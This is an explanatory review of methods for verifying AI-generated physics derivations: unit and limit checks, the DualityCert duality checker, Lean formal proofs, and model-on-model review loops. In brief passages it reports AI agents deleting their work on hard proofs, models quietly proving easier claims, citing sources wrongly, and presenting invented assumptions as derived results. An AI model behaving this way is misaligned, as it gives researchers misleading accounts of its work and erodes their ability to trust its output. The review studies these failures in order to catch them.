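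Simon Foster and Burkhart Wolff published a library of physical quantities for Isabelle, another proof assistant, in 2023. It also stores dimensions as exponent lists and converts between systems of units. Lean4Physics, a project for stating physics problems in Lean, has a unit system too. Tools like these let a formal derivation include units on every line, and the proof assistant will reject a line whose units are inconsistent, but they still can't determine f(θ₀).

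### How many model errors a unit check would catch

The published evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that a unit check would catch only a small share of errors. *EngTrace* and *CMPhysBench*, both covered in the opening section, found very few unit errors among models' wrong answers. Those counts probably understate how many errors a unit check could catch. In *CMPhysBench*, GPT-4o sorted the wrong answers into categories, and an answer that used the wrong law would normally count as a conceptual error even if its units were also wrong.

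*A Verifier-Guided Explainable Reasoning Framework* (2026) scored units and correctness separately for one fine-tuned model. Units were consistent in 89.23% of its physics answers, but only 49.74% of its plain numerical answers and 6.25% of its answers in scientific notation were correct. If the accuracy on plain numerical answers is typical of all its answers, a unit check could have caught at most about one in five wrong answers.

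Nusrat's results include an error that checking units can't catch. To set the dose from a radiation beam, a physicist sometimes has to correct for distance by multiplying by ((100 + d)/100)², where d is the depth in centimetres at which the dose peaks. The correction is a ratio of two lengths, so it has no units. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left it out in 19 of 20 calculations that needed it. In the case Nusrat prints, the omission changes the machine setting by 3%.

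The four best models in that test scored between 99.3% and 100%. Only five of their answers contained a model's own error, and in three of those a misplaced decimal point made a dose wrong by a factor of ten. Checking units doesn't catch such errors either, but a rough estimate of the right size does. Hofmann and colleagues treat such estimates as a check in their own right. They give the example of sunlight, which delivers about a kilowatt per square metre, roughly the power of a toaster.

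Manzhos and Sokolova give a much higher figure, an average detection rate of 66% and a maximum of 90%, based on a statistical model of C++ programs. For misused variables, their estimate relies on the chance that two variables picked at random have different dimensions. Real mistakes are rarely random, and a dimensional check will not catch a mix-up between two lengths, such as a radius and a diameter.

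### Limits, symmetry and conservation laws

A limiting case is an extreme setting in which the answer is already known. Hofmann and colleagues use the example of a block sliding down a slope of angle α with friction coefficient μ. Its acceleration is g(sin α − μ cos α). At 90 degrees the slope is vertical and the block falls freely, so the acceleration must be g. A model that swapped the sine and cosine would get −μg, an error that a units check would miss because −μg also has units of acceleration. Substituting 27 degrees doesn't provide the same test because the correct value isn't known beforehand.

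The usual limit for a pendulum is a very small swing, and error (b) passes this test because the wrong term shrinks to zero. At the opposite limit, as θ₀ approaches 180 degrees, the true period grows without bound, because a pendulum on a stiff rod released from almost straight up can take arbitrarily long to fall. The correct formula with θ₀²/16 stays finite there because it applies only to moderate swings, so a checker that ignored this range would wrongly reject it. No limit in L, g or θ₀ exposes error (c), since the two periods always differ by the same factor. Exposing it would require varying how the mass is spread along the rod, and the formula has no symbol for that.

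Symmetry can determine the answer at particular points. At the center of an evenly charged ring, the electric field is zero because the field from each bit of charge cancels the field from the bit opposite. A formula that gives a nonzero field there is wrong. *PhySense* (2025), a test of whether models reason from principles, includes problems where symmetry shows that a complicated integral is zero.

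Testing a result against conservation laws requires someone to decide which laws apply. Suppose a 2 kg cart moving at 3 m/s hits a 1 kg cart at rest and sticks to it. Momentum conservation requires the pair to move off at 2 m/s. If the carts had instead bounced apart without losing energy, they would have left at 1 and 4 m/s, with the same total momentum. A momentum check would therefore pass an answer that wrongly treats the carts as bouncing apart. Adding a check that kinetic energy is conserved would make things worse, because it would reject the right answer, in which kinetic energy falls from 9 joules to 6 when the carts stick.

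Yang and colleagues automate that decision with a library of 147 templates for physical laws. The model writes its reasoning as pseudocode, a second model translates it into Python, and a checker attaches the relevant templates to the program's variables. The checker tests whether conservation laws and force balances hold and whether the intermediate steps agree with the final answer. It also changes the inputs to test whether the output changes in the expected direction. For example, doubling a pendulum's length should lengthen its period, but under error (a) the period gets shorter.

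The physics verifier that Deng and colleagues built for simulations similarly uses small systems that a computer can solve exactly, known symmetries, and settings where a formula already exists. In the task about particles in a trap, these tests helped expose a missing rescaling of the density.

Tests used in training can be much weaker than their names suggest. The reward in *Physics-R1* (2026) has a part for dimensions, which a model earns if its solution contains at least one unit and SymPy recognizes every unit in it, even if the solution gives a period in kilograms. The part for conservation laws is better designed because it doesn't reward a model for meeting a condition that wrong answers can also meet. On about 3,100 problems, the model loses points if its answer violates a balance of inputs and outputs by more than 5%, but it gains nothing for meeting the balance.

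### The tests in DualityCert

Yu's program applies this approach to claims that no one can settle by direct calculation. In 1994, Nathan Seiberg proposed that certain pairs of theories with different particles and forces behave identically at low energies, a relationship now called Seiberg duality. One theory may have strong forces where the other has weak ones, which makes the duality useful but hard to test directly. The original evidence for it was a set of consistency checks.

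DualityCert takes a proposed pair of such theories. Each theory is a diagram in which the nodes stand for forces and the arrows for matter fields. It also has a superpotential, a polynomial that encodes how the fields interact. Every field carries an R-charge, a number that tells how it transforms under a particular symmetry. The program runs four families of tests, all with exact arithmetic:

- **Anomalies.** An anomaly is a quantum effect that can spoil a symmetry. The anomalies that would make a force inconsistent must cancel within each theory. Those of the remaining symmetries need not cancel, but they keep the same value at every energy, so the two theories must agree on them.
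- **Superpotential.** Every term must respect the symmetries of the forces, and its R-charges must add up to 2.
- **Central charge.** This number, called a, is a rough measure of how much a theory contains. The two theories must give the same value.
- **Chiral ring.** The program lists simple combinations of fields, which correspond to closed paths in the diagram, and compares the two lists up to a maximum length.

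The main anomaly test uses the sum

Tr R³ = Σ (N² − 1) + Σ d (R − 1)³

The first sum runs over the forces, where a force with symmetry group SU(N) contributes N² − 1. The second runs over the matter fields, where d is the number of components of a field and R is its R-charge.

Seiberg's original duality claims that two theories describe the same low-energy physics, so their cubic R-symmetry anomalies must match. One theory has the group SU(3), which contributes 8 to the anomaly, and five kinds of quark. The quarks and their partners have 30 components with R = 2/5, which contribute 30 × (−3/5)³ = −6.48, so the total is 1.52. The other theory has the group SU(2), which contributes 3. Its 20 quark components with R = 3/5 contribute −1.28, and its 25 extra fields with R = 4/5 contribute −0.2, so the total is again 1.52. Without the extra fields it would be 1.72, and the claim would fail.

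These tests overlap. DualityCert calculates the central charge as a = (3/32)(3 Tr R³ − Tr R), so two theories that agree on Tr R³ and Tr R automatically agree on a. Deleting a term from the superpotential changes neither trace, and the remaining terms can still pass the superpotential test. Of the four families of tests, only the chiral-ring comparison can detect such a deletion.

### Repairing broken claims

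Yu used the program to test how well language models can repair a faulty claim when a verifier checks their attempts. Yu took pairs of theories that passed every test the program could judge and damaged one theory in each pair. This produced 145 broken claims: 38 with a deleted superpotential term, 13 with a flipped sign, 52 with altered R-charges and 42 with a changed group size. A model received both theories and had to return a complete corrected version of the damaged one. Copying the intact theory did not count, because any theory matches itself.

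Yu preregistered the study, fixing the comparisons and the statistical method before the first model call of the main experiment, so the results could not influence which comparisons were reported. Yu ran DeepSeek-Chat and Qwen-Plus on all the claims three times under each procedure, and later added MiniMax-M2.5 under a separate plan, also fixed in advance. The table gives the share of claims repaired, averaged over the three runs. The figures in the last row follow from Yu's estimated differences.

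| Procedure | DeepSeek-Chat | Qwen-Plus | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 8.3% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Up to five rounds, told only that the last try failed | 16.6% | 14.0% | 23.2% |
| Up to five rounds, told which tests failed | 14.7% | 22.8% | 26.0% |
| Up to eleven separate attempts | 41.8% | 17.0% | 54.0% |
| The first three procedures in turn, up to eleven attempts | 31.5% | 31.7% | 45.0% |

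Retrying helped every model, even when the only feedback was that the last attempt had failed. The gain over a single attempt was 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-Chat and 7.1 for Qwen-Plus. Naming the failed tests added another 8.7 points for Qwen-Plus but made no detectable difference for the other two models. When Yu kept the same message format but replaced the test names with placeholders, Qwen-Plus did 6.4 points worse, so at least some of its gain seems to have come from the names.

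With eleven attempts allowed, the better strategy depended on the model. Working through the three procedures in turn did 10.3 points worse than separate attempts for DeepSeek-Chat and 14.7 points better for Qwen-Plus. Both differences are well outside the statistical noise. The results in the table suggest that the reversal comes from the separate attempts, which worked far better for DeepSeek-Chat than for Qwen-Plus, while the sequence of procedures repaired just under a third of the claims with either model.

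The comparison is somewhat uneven because one unusable reply ended work on a claim in the procedures with several rounds, whereas the separate attempts continued past it. Between 32% and 35% of DeepSeek-Chat's and Qwen-Plus's runs with named tests ended in such a reply. Yu also cautions that the two strategies differ in several ways, so the result does not identify a single cause.

Claims with two faults were much harder to repair. In exploratory runs on 120 of them, DeepSeek-Chat repaired at most 8 (7%) under any procedure. None of the three models is among the strongest available, so these rates are weak evidence of what the best current models could do.

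### Why the certificate is not a proof

A claim that passes receives a certificate that none of the tests the program ran found an inconsistency. The claim may still be wrong. A formula for a period, for example, can have units of time and give the wrong period. Similarly, two dual theories must agree on every quantity that stays fixed between high and low energies, but theories that agree on a few of those quantities may not be dual.

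The certificate also doesn't require every test to be judged. DualityCert lists 23 tests and judges 11 of them on a typical correct pair. The other 12 include comparisons that physicists would want to see, such as the superconformal index, a much more detailed count of a theory's states. The program records these as unjudged and issues the certificate anyway. It also takes the R-charges as given, without the further calculation needed to find out whether they hold at low energies, and does not check for a known anomaly that can make SU(2) theories inconsistent.

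A failure isn't always conclusive either. The chiral-ring test compares paths of equal length, but a duality can turn a single field in one theory into two fields in the other, so the test could reject two theories that are dual. Yu therefore calls the comparison a proxy, not a condition that every true duality must meet.

The experiment can't measure how often DualityCert passes a false claim, because Yu kept a damaged claim only if the program rejected it. Yu dropped 52 others because their verdicts were unexpected, and some of those may have been damaged claims that passed. The repair rates have the same limitation, because a repair counted as a success when DualityCert certified it, and no one checked separately that the repaired theories were dual.

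## The view that derivations should be proved in a formal language

A formal proof establishes more than a certificate from DualityCert, because it shows that a claim follows from its stated assumptions. To produce one, someone writes the assumptions, the claim and the steps between them in a language that a proof assistant such as Lean can check. Krippendorf and colleagues want physicists to do this for results that AI systems derive. If the formal version faithfully expresses the intended claim and the proof passes Lean's check, nobody has to trust the system that wrote it.

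A proof can also establish a claim about every possible system, which numerical tests can't. Krippendorf and colleagues hope for theorems that rule out whole classes of models, or that list every explanation of dark matter a given framework allows. Two of the three have a stake in the idea, because Tooby-Smith started Physlib, the largest physics library for Lean, and Sarra works for a company that builds formalisation tools.

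Michael Douglas also favors formal proof because of the kind of mistake AI systems make. In *Axioms for physical reasoning*, Douglas argues that they typically err by presenting an invented assumption as if they had derived it, since software can already catch bad algebra. In Lean, every assumption must appear either in the theorem itself or on a list that Lean can print.

### How Lean checks a proof

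Every object in Lean has a type, which is the kind of thing it is. The notation `m : ℝ` declares that m is a real number. Statements are types too. The members of the type `0 < m` are the proofs that m is positive, so proving the statement means constructing a member. A proof that P implies Q is a function that takes any proof of P and returns a proof of Q.

Checking a proof then means checking that every part has the right type. A much weaker check of the same kind stops an F# programmer from adding metres to seconds.

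Writing proofs out in this form is tedious, so people use tactics, which are commands that build parts of a proof automatically. One tactic simplifies an expression, another applies a known theorem, and Lean shows after each step what remains to be proved. A separate program called the kernel checks the finished proof, so a wrong proof can't pass because a tactic has a bug or because a language model picked it for bad reasons. The kernel is only a few thousand lines long, so experts can inspect all of it, and anyone still worried about bugs can run the proof through an independent checker.

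Lean lets people leave gaps. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and the keyword `axiom` adds a statement without proof. The command `#print axioms` shows both by listing every unproved statement on which a theorem depends. For a complete proof, the list contains at most three standard principles of logic.

### A theorem about kinetic energy

Krippendorf and colleagues illustrate all this with a small theorem, that kinetic energy is never negative. They first define a particle:

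```
structure Particle where
  mass : ℝ
  velocity : ℝ
  mass_pos : 0 < mass
```

The first two entries are real numbers. The third, `mass_pos`, is a proof that the mass is positive. Anyone who wants to create a particle has to supply that proof, so nobody can create one with a mass of −1.

Next comes the definition of kinetic energy as ½mv², where `p.mass` is the mass of particle p:

```
noncomputable def kineticEnergy (p : Particle) : ℝ :=
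  1 / 2 * p.mass * p.velocity ^ 2
```

The word `noncomputable` tells Lean to use the definition only in proofs and not to run it as a program, since real numbers can have endless digits. The theorem follows:

```
theorem kineticEnergy_nonneg (p : Particle) :
    0 ≤ kineticEnergy p := by
```

The part in brackets makes this a theorem about any particle p. The claim comes after the colon, and `by` means that tactics follow. The proof takes three of them:

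- `unfold kineticEnergy` replaces the name with its definition, so it remains to prove that ½ × mass × velocity² is at least zero.
- `have hm := p.mass_pos` takes the proof of positive mass out of the particle and names it `hm`.
- `positivity` goes through the product factor by factor. One half is positive, the mass is positive because of `hm`, and the square of a real number can't be negative.

Nothing remains to be proved, and the kernel checks the result.

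If the definition of a particle lacked `mass_pos`, the last step would correctly fail, because a mass of −1 and a velocity of 1 give a kinetic energy of −½. The theorem is false without the assumption that masses are positive, which few physicists would bother to write down.

The theorem does not show that ½mv² is the right formula, because the same three lines would prove that the energy is never negative with ⅓ in place of ½. Lean checks that the proof follows from the definitions, but a person has to check that the definitions match the physics.

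### Why assumptions should be hypotheses

A physical assumption can enter Lean as an axiom or as a hypothesis of a theorem. The choice matters because a false axiom can contradict what Lean's mathematical library proves. Suppose someone working on pendulums adds the usual approximation for small swings as an axiom, so that sin θ = θ for every θ. The library contains a proof that sin π = 0. Together these give π = 0, which the library also disproves. Lean can prove any statement from a contradiction, including every wrong formula for the period, so no theorem that relies on the axiom can be trusted.

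The same approximation does no harm as a hypothesis. The theorem would begin "for any θ(t) that satisfies d²θ/dt² = −(g/L)θ" and conclude that the motion repeats after 2π√(L/g). The assumption then affects only that theorem, and anyone using the theorem has to show that their system obeys the equation. The theorem also applies to other systems that obey an equation of this form, such as a weight on a spring. Krippendorf and colleagues therefore discourage axioms for physical assumptions.

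A formalisation can start wherever the calculation starts, so physicists don't have to derive everything from first principles, although many worry that they would. A proof about a pendulum, for example, can assume the pendulum's equation rather than derive it from the atoms in the string. The result is then conditional on the equation, and someone can later prove that the equation follows from a deeper theory, either exactly or in some limit.

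Approximations need more care, because Lean has no symbol for "roughly equal". A theorem about the pendulum's corrected period could state that, for swings below a given angle, 2π√(L/g)(1 + θ₀²/16) differs from the true period by at most some constant times θ₀⁴. Krippendorf and colleagues concede that physicists don't usually write down such bounds, but see it as an advantage of formalisation that physicists would have to do so.

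Pendulum errors (a) and (b) could not pass Lean's check, because no valid proof leads from the pendulum's equation to either formula. Error (c) could pass, because its proof is valid for a weight on a string and Lean can't check whether the real pendulum fits that description.

### Physlib and the two-Higgs-doublet model

Formalisers need a shared library of definitions, or each project has to define energy and momentum again. Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, provides one for mathematics, and Physlib aims to do the same for physics. Physlib began in 2024 as HepLean, a library for particle physics, then broadened under the name PhysLean and later merged with a library for quantum information. It now also covers parts of electromagnetism, quantum field theory and string theory. Its parts start from different physical assumptions, and contributors can prove connections between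 the parts later.

A routine addition to Physlib exposed a mistake in a widely cited paper on the two-Higgs-doublet model, a popular extension of the Standard Model with two Higgs fields instead of one. The model's potential V gives the energy for each choice of field values. If V can fall without limit, the model has no stable lowest state, so physicists need a test for whether V has a lower bound. The widely cited paper, by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel (2006), gives such a test. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) reports choosing their paper because it was mathematical in style and seemed unlikely to contain an error.

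The potential can be written as

V = K₀ J₂(k) + K₀² J₄(k)

Here K₀ is the overall size of the fields and is never negative. The vector k has three components and a length of at most 1, and describes how the two fields relate to each other. We can think of k as a direction, and J₂ and J₄ are numbers that depend on it.

The 2006 argument treats each direction separately. It requires that J₄ be positive or, where J₄ is zero, that J₂ not be negative. If J₄ is positive, the K₀² term dominates at large K₀, so V has a lowest value in that direction. If J₄ is zero and J₂ isn't negative, V never drops below zero. A potential that meets the requirement therefore has a lower bound in every direction. The mistake is to conclude that it has a lower bound overall, because the bounds may decrease without limit from one direction to the next.

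Tooby-Smith found a potential that does this, with J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1. Since k has length at most 1, k₂ is then zero and so is J₂, and the potential passes the test. Now consider the directions k₁ = cos t, k₂ = −sin t, for small angles t. The lowest value of V in each direction is

−J₂²/(4J₄) = −sin²t / (4(1 − cos t)²) = −¼ cot²(t/2)

For t = 0.1 this is about −100, and for t = 0.01 it is about −10,000. It falls without limit as t shrinks toward zero, although at t = 0 the floor is zero. Someone who checked the directions one by one, by hand or by computer, would find a floor in each.

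The error in the argument was to confuse "every direction has a floor" with "a single floor holds for all directions". The two are easy to confuse in ordinary prose. In Lean they are different statements, and Lean will not accept a proof of the first as a proof of the second.

A failed proof doesn't show that a claim is false, because the claim may just be hard to prove. Tooby-Smith therefore used Lean to prove that the counterexample satisfies the 2006 condition and has no floor. The paper also gives a correct condition, with a Lean proof. There must be a single number c such that, in every direction, J₄ is not negative and, wherever J₂ is negative, J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄. Then −c is a floor in every direction.

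The error probably did little damage to later work, because it affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists use just the K₀² term, for which the 2006 results stand. Tooby-Smith believes that this is the first non-trivial error in a physics paper found through formalisation, and finds it worrying that it turned up in one of the first research papers anyone tried to formalise. One case is not enough to estimate how common such errors are, but the paper wasn't chosen because it looked suspicious. The work did not use AI extensively, so it is evidence for the value of formal proof, but not for the reliability of the AI agents that now write much of the formal code.

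### Checking a repaired proof

The generalized quantum Stein's lemma is a case where people had already found the mistake. The lemma concerns an experimenter who receives n quantum systems and must decide whether each is in a certain state ρ, or whether together they are in some other state from a set Sₙ. The experimenter accepts a fixed chance of failing to recognise ρ. The chance βₙ of the opposite mistake, taking another state for ρ, can then shrink exponentially as n grows, and the lemma gives the best possible rate:

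lim −(1/n) log βₙ = lim (1/n) min D(ρⁿ‖σ)

The limits are for large n, the minimum is over the states σ in Sₙ, and ρⁿ stands for n copies of ρ. D is the relative entropy, a measure of how easily one can tell two states apart.

Researchers published a proof of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma in 2010, and others found a gap in it in 2023. New proofs followed, including one by Hayashi and Yamasaki in 2024. Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati translated that proof into Lean in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025). The argument held up, but they had to fix some smaller imprecisions to formalize it.

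Two of these involved infinity. The relative entropy of some pairs of states is infinite. One step of the 2024 proof subtracted one relative entropy from another, which is meaningless if both are infinite. Another step repeatedly shrank a gap by a fixed factor, starting from "any sequence" of states. An infinite gap stays infinite when shrunk this way, so the proof has to start from a sequence with a finite gap. Both repairs were easy. Meiburg and colleagues caught the problem only because they had let relative entropy be infinite in Lean. Lean's libraries often assign zero to quantities that are otherwise undefined, and under that convention they would have missed the faulty step.

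In October 2025 their proof still relied on a few standard facts they had stated without proof, such as the rule that processing two quantum states can't make them easier to tell apart. Their library then had more than 1,000 theorems and 15,000 lines of code. According to *Lean-Quantum* (2026), the library has since become part of Physlib.

### When the library lacks the mathematics

Lean can't check a derivation until someone has defined everything in it, which is a serious obstacle in physics. By 24 September 2026, Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, had 289,120 theorems and 137,019 definitions from 772 contributors. Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization of QFT*, judged that it covered the undergraduate curriculum fairly well but was still far from supporting research in differential geometry, partial differential equations or Lie groups, all of which physicists use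 constantly.

Douglas and colleagues found a way around this problem in their own project. They set out to construct the free scalar field, the simplest quantum field, whose particles don't interact. Physicists define such a field by averaging over all its possible configurations, but the usual formula for the average starts from a uniform measure on those configurations, which doesn't exist. A rigorous treatment must instead build a suitable probability measure and prove that it has certain properties, such as staying the same under rotation. They chose a version of these requirements by the mathematical physicists James Glimm and Arthur Jaffe, partly because it relies on probability theory, which Mathlib covers well.

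Even so, they needed theorems that Mathlib lacked. Their first release assumed three of them as axioms, including Minlos' theorem, which guarantees that the measure exists. They and other Lean users later proved or avoided all three, and the construction now depends only on Lean and Mathlib. Using axioms was reasonable here because each was a known mathematical theorem that someone could prove later.

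The project also documents how quickly coding agents improved. It began in July 2025, when the team asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 to translate an informal outline into Lean. The results were poor, and the team wrote the basic definitions by hand. Agents then wrote most of the proofs. When an agent got stuck, the team asked it to propose a simpler lemma that would complete the proof, temporarily assumed that lemma and added it to a list. Some of these lemmas could have been false, so the team tried numerical examples and asked other models for an opinion. The agents also tended to give up on hard proofs and delete their work, and the team had to tell them not to. By February 2026 Claude Code could prove Bochner's theorem, a classical result about probability measures, in two days with almost no help.

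A mathematician who joined the team later caught one of the worst mistakes. The team had defined the correlation between field values at two points with the integral that physicists always use. This integral converges only conditionally, so its value depends on how one takes the limit, and in some contexts it could count as zero. The team replaced it with a formula that doesn't have this problem.

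### When no rigorous proof exists

A harder objection is that many arguments in physics aren't rigorous and can't be made so today. Douglas and colleagues accept part of this. They think loose definitions help physicists explore an idea before it takes its final form, and that a rigid formalism can get in the way.

Douglas's formalization of the Seiberg–Witten solution is the most developed reply. In 1994 Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten worked out the exact low-energy behavior of a theory related to the one that describes the strong nuclear force. Physicists do not doubt the result, but proving it from first principles would require constructing the theory rigorously, which is a large part of a problem with a million-dollar prize.

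Douglas's Lean version instead takes eight physical postulates, labelled H0 to H7, as hypotheses. One of them requires that the theory become singular only where a charged particle becomes massless. For the simplest case, the only axioms beyond logic are five classical theorems that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. From these postulates and axioms, Lean confirms that the strength of the force is fixed for every vacuum state of the theory, up to a choice of which charges to call electric and which magnetic. Seiberg and Witten had assumed that there are exactly two singular points apart from the one at infinity, and Douglas derived this from the postulates for a certain class of curves.

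The main difficulty was that some postulates turned out to say nothing. H6 describes a function F as the sum of two known terms and a series of corrections:

F = (known terms) + c₁Λ⁴ + c₂Λ⁸ + …

Here Λ is a fixed energy scale, and the coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on depend on the same variable as F. The first version restricted these coefficients so little that almost any F qualified, since we can set c₁ to (F − known terms)/Λ⁴ and the others to zero. Douglas repaired H6 by specifying how each coefficient changes when its variable is rescaled.

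Lean accepts empty hypotheses, so people have to look for them. Whenever a hypothesis claims that something exists, Douglas asks whether that thing could be built from the quantity the hypothesis is supposed to constrain.

Formalising H5 exposed imprecise wording in textbooks, which describe a symmetry that returns the vacuum states to where they started after four steps. In the simplest version of the theory, they return after two. Each step multiplies the underlying field by i, but the vacuum states are labelled by the square of the field, so each step flips the sign of the label.

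A reader has to judge the postulates, the five classical theorems, and the definitions that link the mathematics to physics. That is still far less to check than the whole argument, and Douglas proposes the same method as a standard for results that AI systems generate. The demonstration only partly tests that proposal, because physicists had trusted this result for three decades and Douglas knew what the postulates had to imply. A wrong postulate would be harder to spot in the derivation of a new result. The version for larger symmetry groups is much less complete, since it assumes most of the difficult geometry in one large axiom.

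### How well models write these proofs

*Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the first test of models on physics in Lean, is now mostly useful for showing how much models have improved. It contains 200 problems from textbooks and competition exercises, written as Lean theorems. Lean proves statements rather than finding answers, so a problem such as "find the acceleration" became "prove that the acceleration is 6 m/s²". One expert wrote each statement and at least two others checked it.

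Each model had 16 attempts at each problem and passed if Lean accepted any of them. The test came with PhysLib, a small library of units and physical laws (unrelated to Physlib). The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proved 39.5% of the theorems with the library and 7.5% without it. Across the eight models, the library added 11.75 percentage points on average. None of the three commercial models proved any of the 34 hardest problems, while the best specialised prover proved about 9% of them.

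These scores measure only part of the work. To write each statement, the team first had a language model solve the problem, then extracted the physical laws from the solution and listed them as hypotheses. In one competition problem, the statement supplies the balance of forces in both directions and formulas for the friction and the contact force, which leaves mostly algebra. A model could do well on such problems and still choose the wrong laws when it has to set up a problem itself.

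Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysProver*, tried to train a prover specialized in physics. They extracted about 3,200 lemmas from PhysLean and set aside 250 for testing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote ten new conjectures for each remaining lemma, 29,330 in all. Only 6,971 were valid Lean, and existing provers could prove 2,608 of those. The proved conjectures and the remaining lemmas gave 5,541 training examples. The researchers used these to train a small open model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, rewarding it whenever Lean accepted a proof that did not contain `sorry`.

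With 16 attempts per lemma, the trained model proved 36.4% of the test set, compared with 34.0% for the original model, 34.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26.4% for GPT-5. The gain from training is six lemmas out of 250, which could easily be noise. The more interesting result is that a model with 7 billion parameters kept up with the large commercial models of 2025.

Later systems have overtaken all of these. Krippendorf and colleagues report in October 2026 that the latest general-purpose models and agents tend to beat specialised provers that write a proof in one go. In July, a system from the company Axiom Math earned a perfect score on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean. In September, Anthropic released a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. OpenAI proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids pushed by an outside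 force, can become infinite in finite time, and published a Lean version with the proof.

Krippendorf and colleagues conclude that people can now leave the proof to an AI system once they have the right statement. They find AI systems less reliable at writing the statement and the definitions behind it, because Lean does not flag unsuitable definitions. The systems are weaker still at organising a library.

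### What formalisation costs

Until recently the strongest objection to formal proof was the time it took. Formalising a single textbook page took about a week, according to Douglas and colleagues. They estimate that Mathlib's several hundred active contributors together formalised the equivalent of one textbook every two months. Most physicists saw little sense in spending months to confirm a result they already believed.

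Agents have reduced the effort that formalising takes. Krippendorf and colleagues cite a project that produced 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks, and they think many problems are now worth formalising that would never have justified the effort before. But someone still has to maintain the results. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and no person is going to review it. In March 2026 about 2,300 contributions to Mathlib were waiting for a reviewer. Mathlib can pay some of its reviewers. Physlib can't, so it has created a separate area, PhyslibAlpha, where contributions get a lighter review than in the core library.

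The kernel checks the proof, however long it is, so someone who just wants to know whether a theorem is true has to read only the statement and the definitions it uses. For Fermat's Last Theorem, these are the definitions of whole numbers, addition and powers. Stein's lemma needs definitions of quantum states, measurements and relative entropy, and a mistake in any of them could change what the theorem means. Formal proof therefore saves less reading in physics than its successes in mathematics suggest.

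Douglas and colleagues found long algebraic calculations surprisingly hard to do in Lean, and see little point in moving them there when a good computer algebra system should be completely reliable. Branch cuts are a reason to be less confident about that. Douglas and colleagues would rather have such systems produce certificates that Lean can check, and use Lean for the conventions and conditions around the algebra. They give the example of the muon's magnetic moment, where theory and experiment disagreed for years because of a wrong sign convention.

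## The view that language models should review one another's derivations

Most derivations in physics papers mix algebra with prose and appeals to earlier results. Many use definitions that proof assistants lack, and a program can recompute only some of their steps. A language model can read the whole derivation, follow the algebra, and assess whether an approximation applies or a cited theorem establishes what the derivation needs. If it also reads the problem, it may catch pendulum error (c), treating the rod as a weight on a string, which the other checks can miss.

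Model review is also cheaper than review by a physicist. The GPT-5 checks that Woodward and colleagues ran cost about 27 cents a problem. Model reviewers have found real mistakes, including the missing factor in the cosmic-string project and some errors in experts' own answers.

### The writer-and-reviewer loop

The usual arrangement gives writing and reviewing to separate sessions:

1. A writer model gets the problem and produces a complete derivation.
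2. A reviewer model gets the problem and the finished derivation in a fresh context, meaning a new session without the writer's notes and failed attempts. It looks for faults.
3. The writer gets the reviewer's report and revises the derivation or starts again.
4. The loop ends when the reviewer accepts the derivation, or when it reaches a limit on rounds or time.

The clearest description of such a system comes from mathematics. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain that a model tends to accept its own arguments when it checks a proof in the same session in which it wrote it. Their reviewers therefore see only the problem and the proof. They also found that a reviewer told to check everything at once missed critical faults, so they split the job. One reviewer compares the problem statement word by word with the original, because models sometimes prove an easier claim. It also looks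 up the citations. Without a dedicated check, a high percentage of the citations in proofs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 contained errors. A second reviewer checks the logic step by step. Another agent reads the reports and decides whether to accept the proof or start another round.

Physicists have built similar systems. *SciAgent* (2025) has a version for physics olympiad problems, with separate agents for writing and reviewing. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol does the research and writes a draft, Claude Opus 5.5 reviews it once, and GPT-6.1 Sol has two hours to respond. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes a review panel modelled on the internal review of a large particle physics collaboration. One reviewer sees only the task and the result, as an outside referee would, while another also reads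 the project's methods and conventions.

When a loop of writing and review ends only once the reviewer accepts a derivation, repeated submissions raise the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Suppose the reviewer accepts 5% of wrong derivations and the writer's first ten are all wrong. If the reviewer's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts one of the ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The loop then ends with a wrong derivation, and the error can spread to later work that builds on it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) therefore sets the goal of rejecting as many wrong solutions as possible while keeping the rate of false rejections below a small fixed limit.

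### Do the loops work?

Early evidence against the idea came from Huang and colleagues, who found in 2023 that a model's answers got less accurate when it tried to correct itself in the same conversation without outside feedback. Song (2026) cites that finding in *When Does a Second Model Help?* as one reason to look for more independent reviewers. Models have since become much stronger, and current systems provide much of what the 2023 set-up lacked, such as a separate session, tools for running code and reports from other models.

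Reviewing in a fresh session may matter less than its advocates think. Song had a model look for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of software, tutorials and presentation scripts that it had written. The model scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right. That difference is well within the noise. The model also did not see the original request in the new session, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting fresh.

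*When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of such review in physics. The tests used three textbook problems in quantum field theory and string theory, such as finding the lifetime of a heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones. In one set of 900 runs, the model DeepSeek-R1 70B both wrote and criticised the solutions for up to four rounds, and a third role, the judge, scored each version out of 100. The average score rose from 67.3 for the first attempt to 80.7 for the last. Telling the critic to be strict or adversarial did not help when the writer and critic came from the same model family.

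The critic, however, could see the reference solution and was told not to reveal it, a set-up that Niarchos and colleagues compare to tutoring. Their result shows that a writer can use good criticism, but a critic of new research has no solution to look at. The scores also depended heavily on the judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to the string theory problem, QwQ-32B as judge passed 31% of the runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed about 1%.

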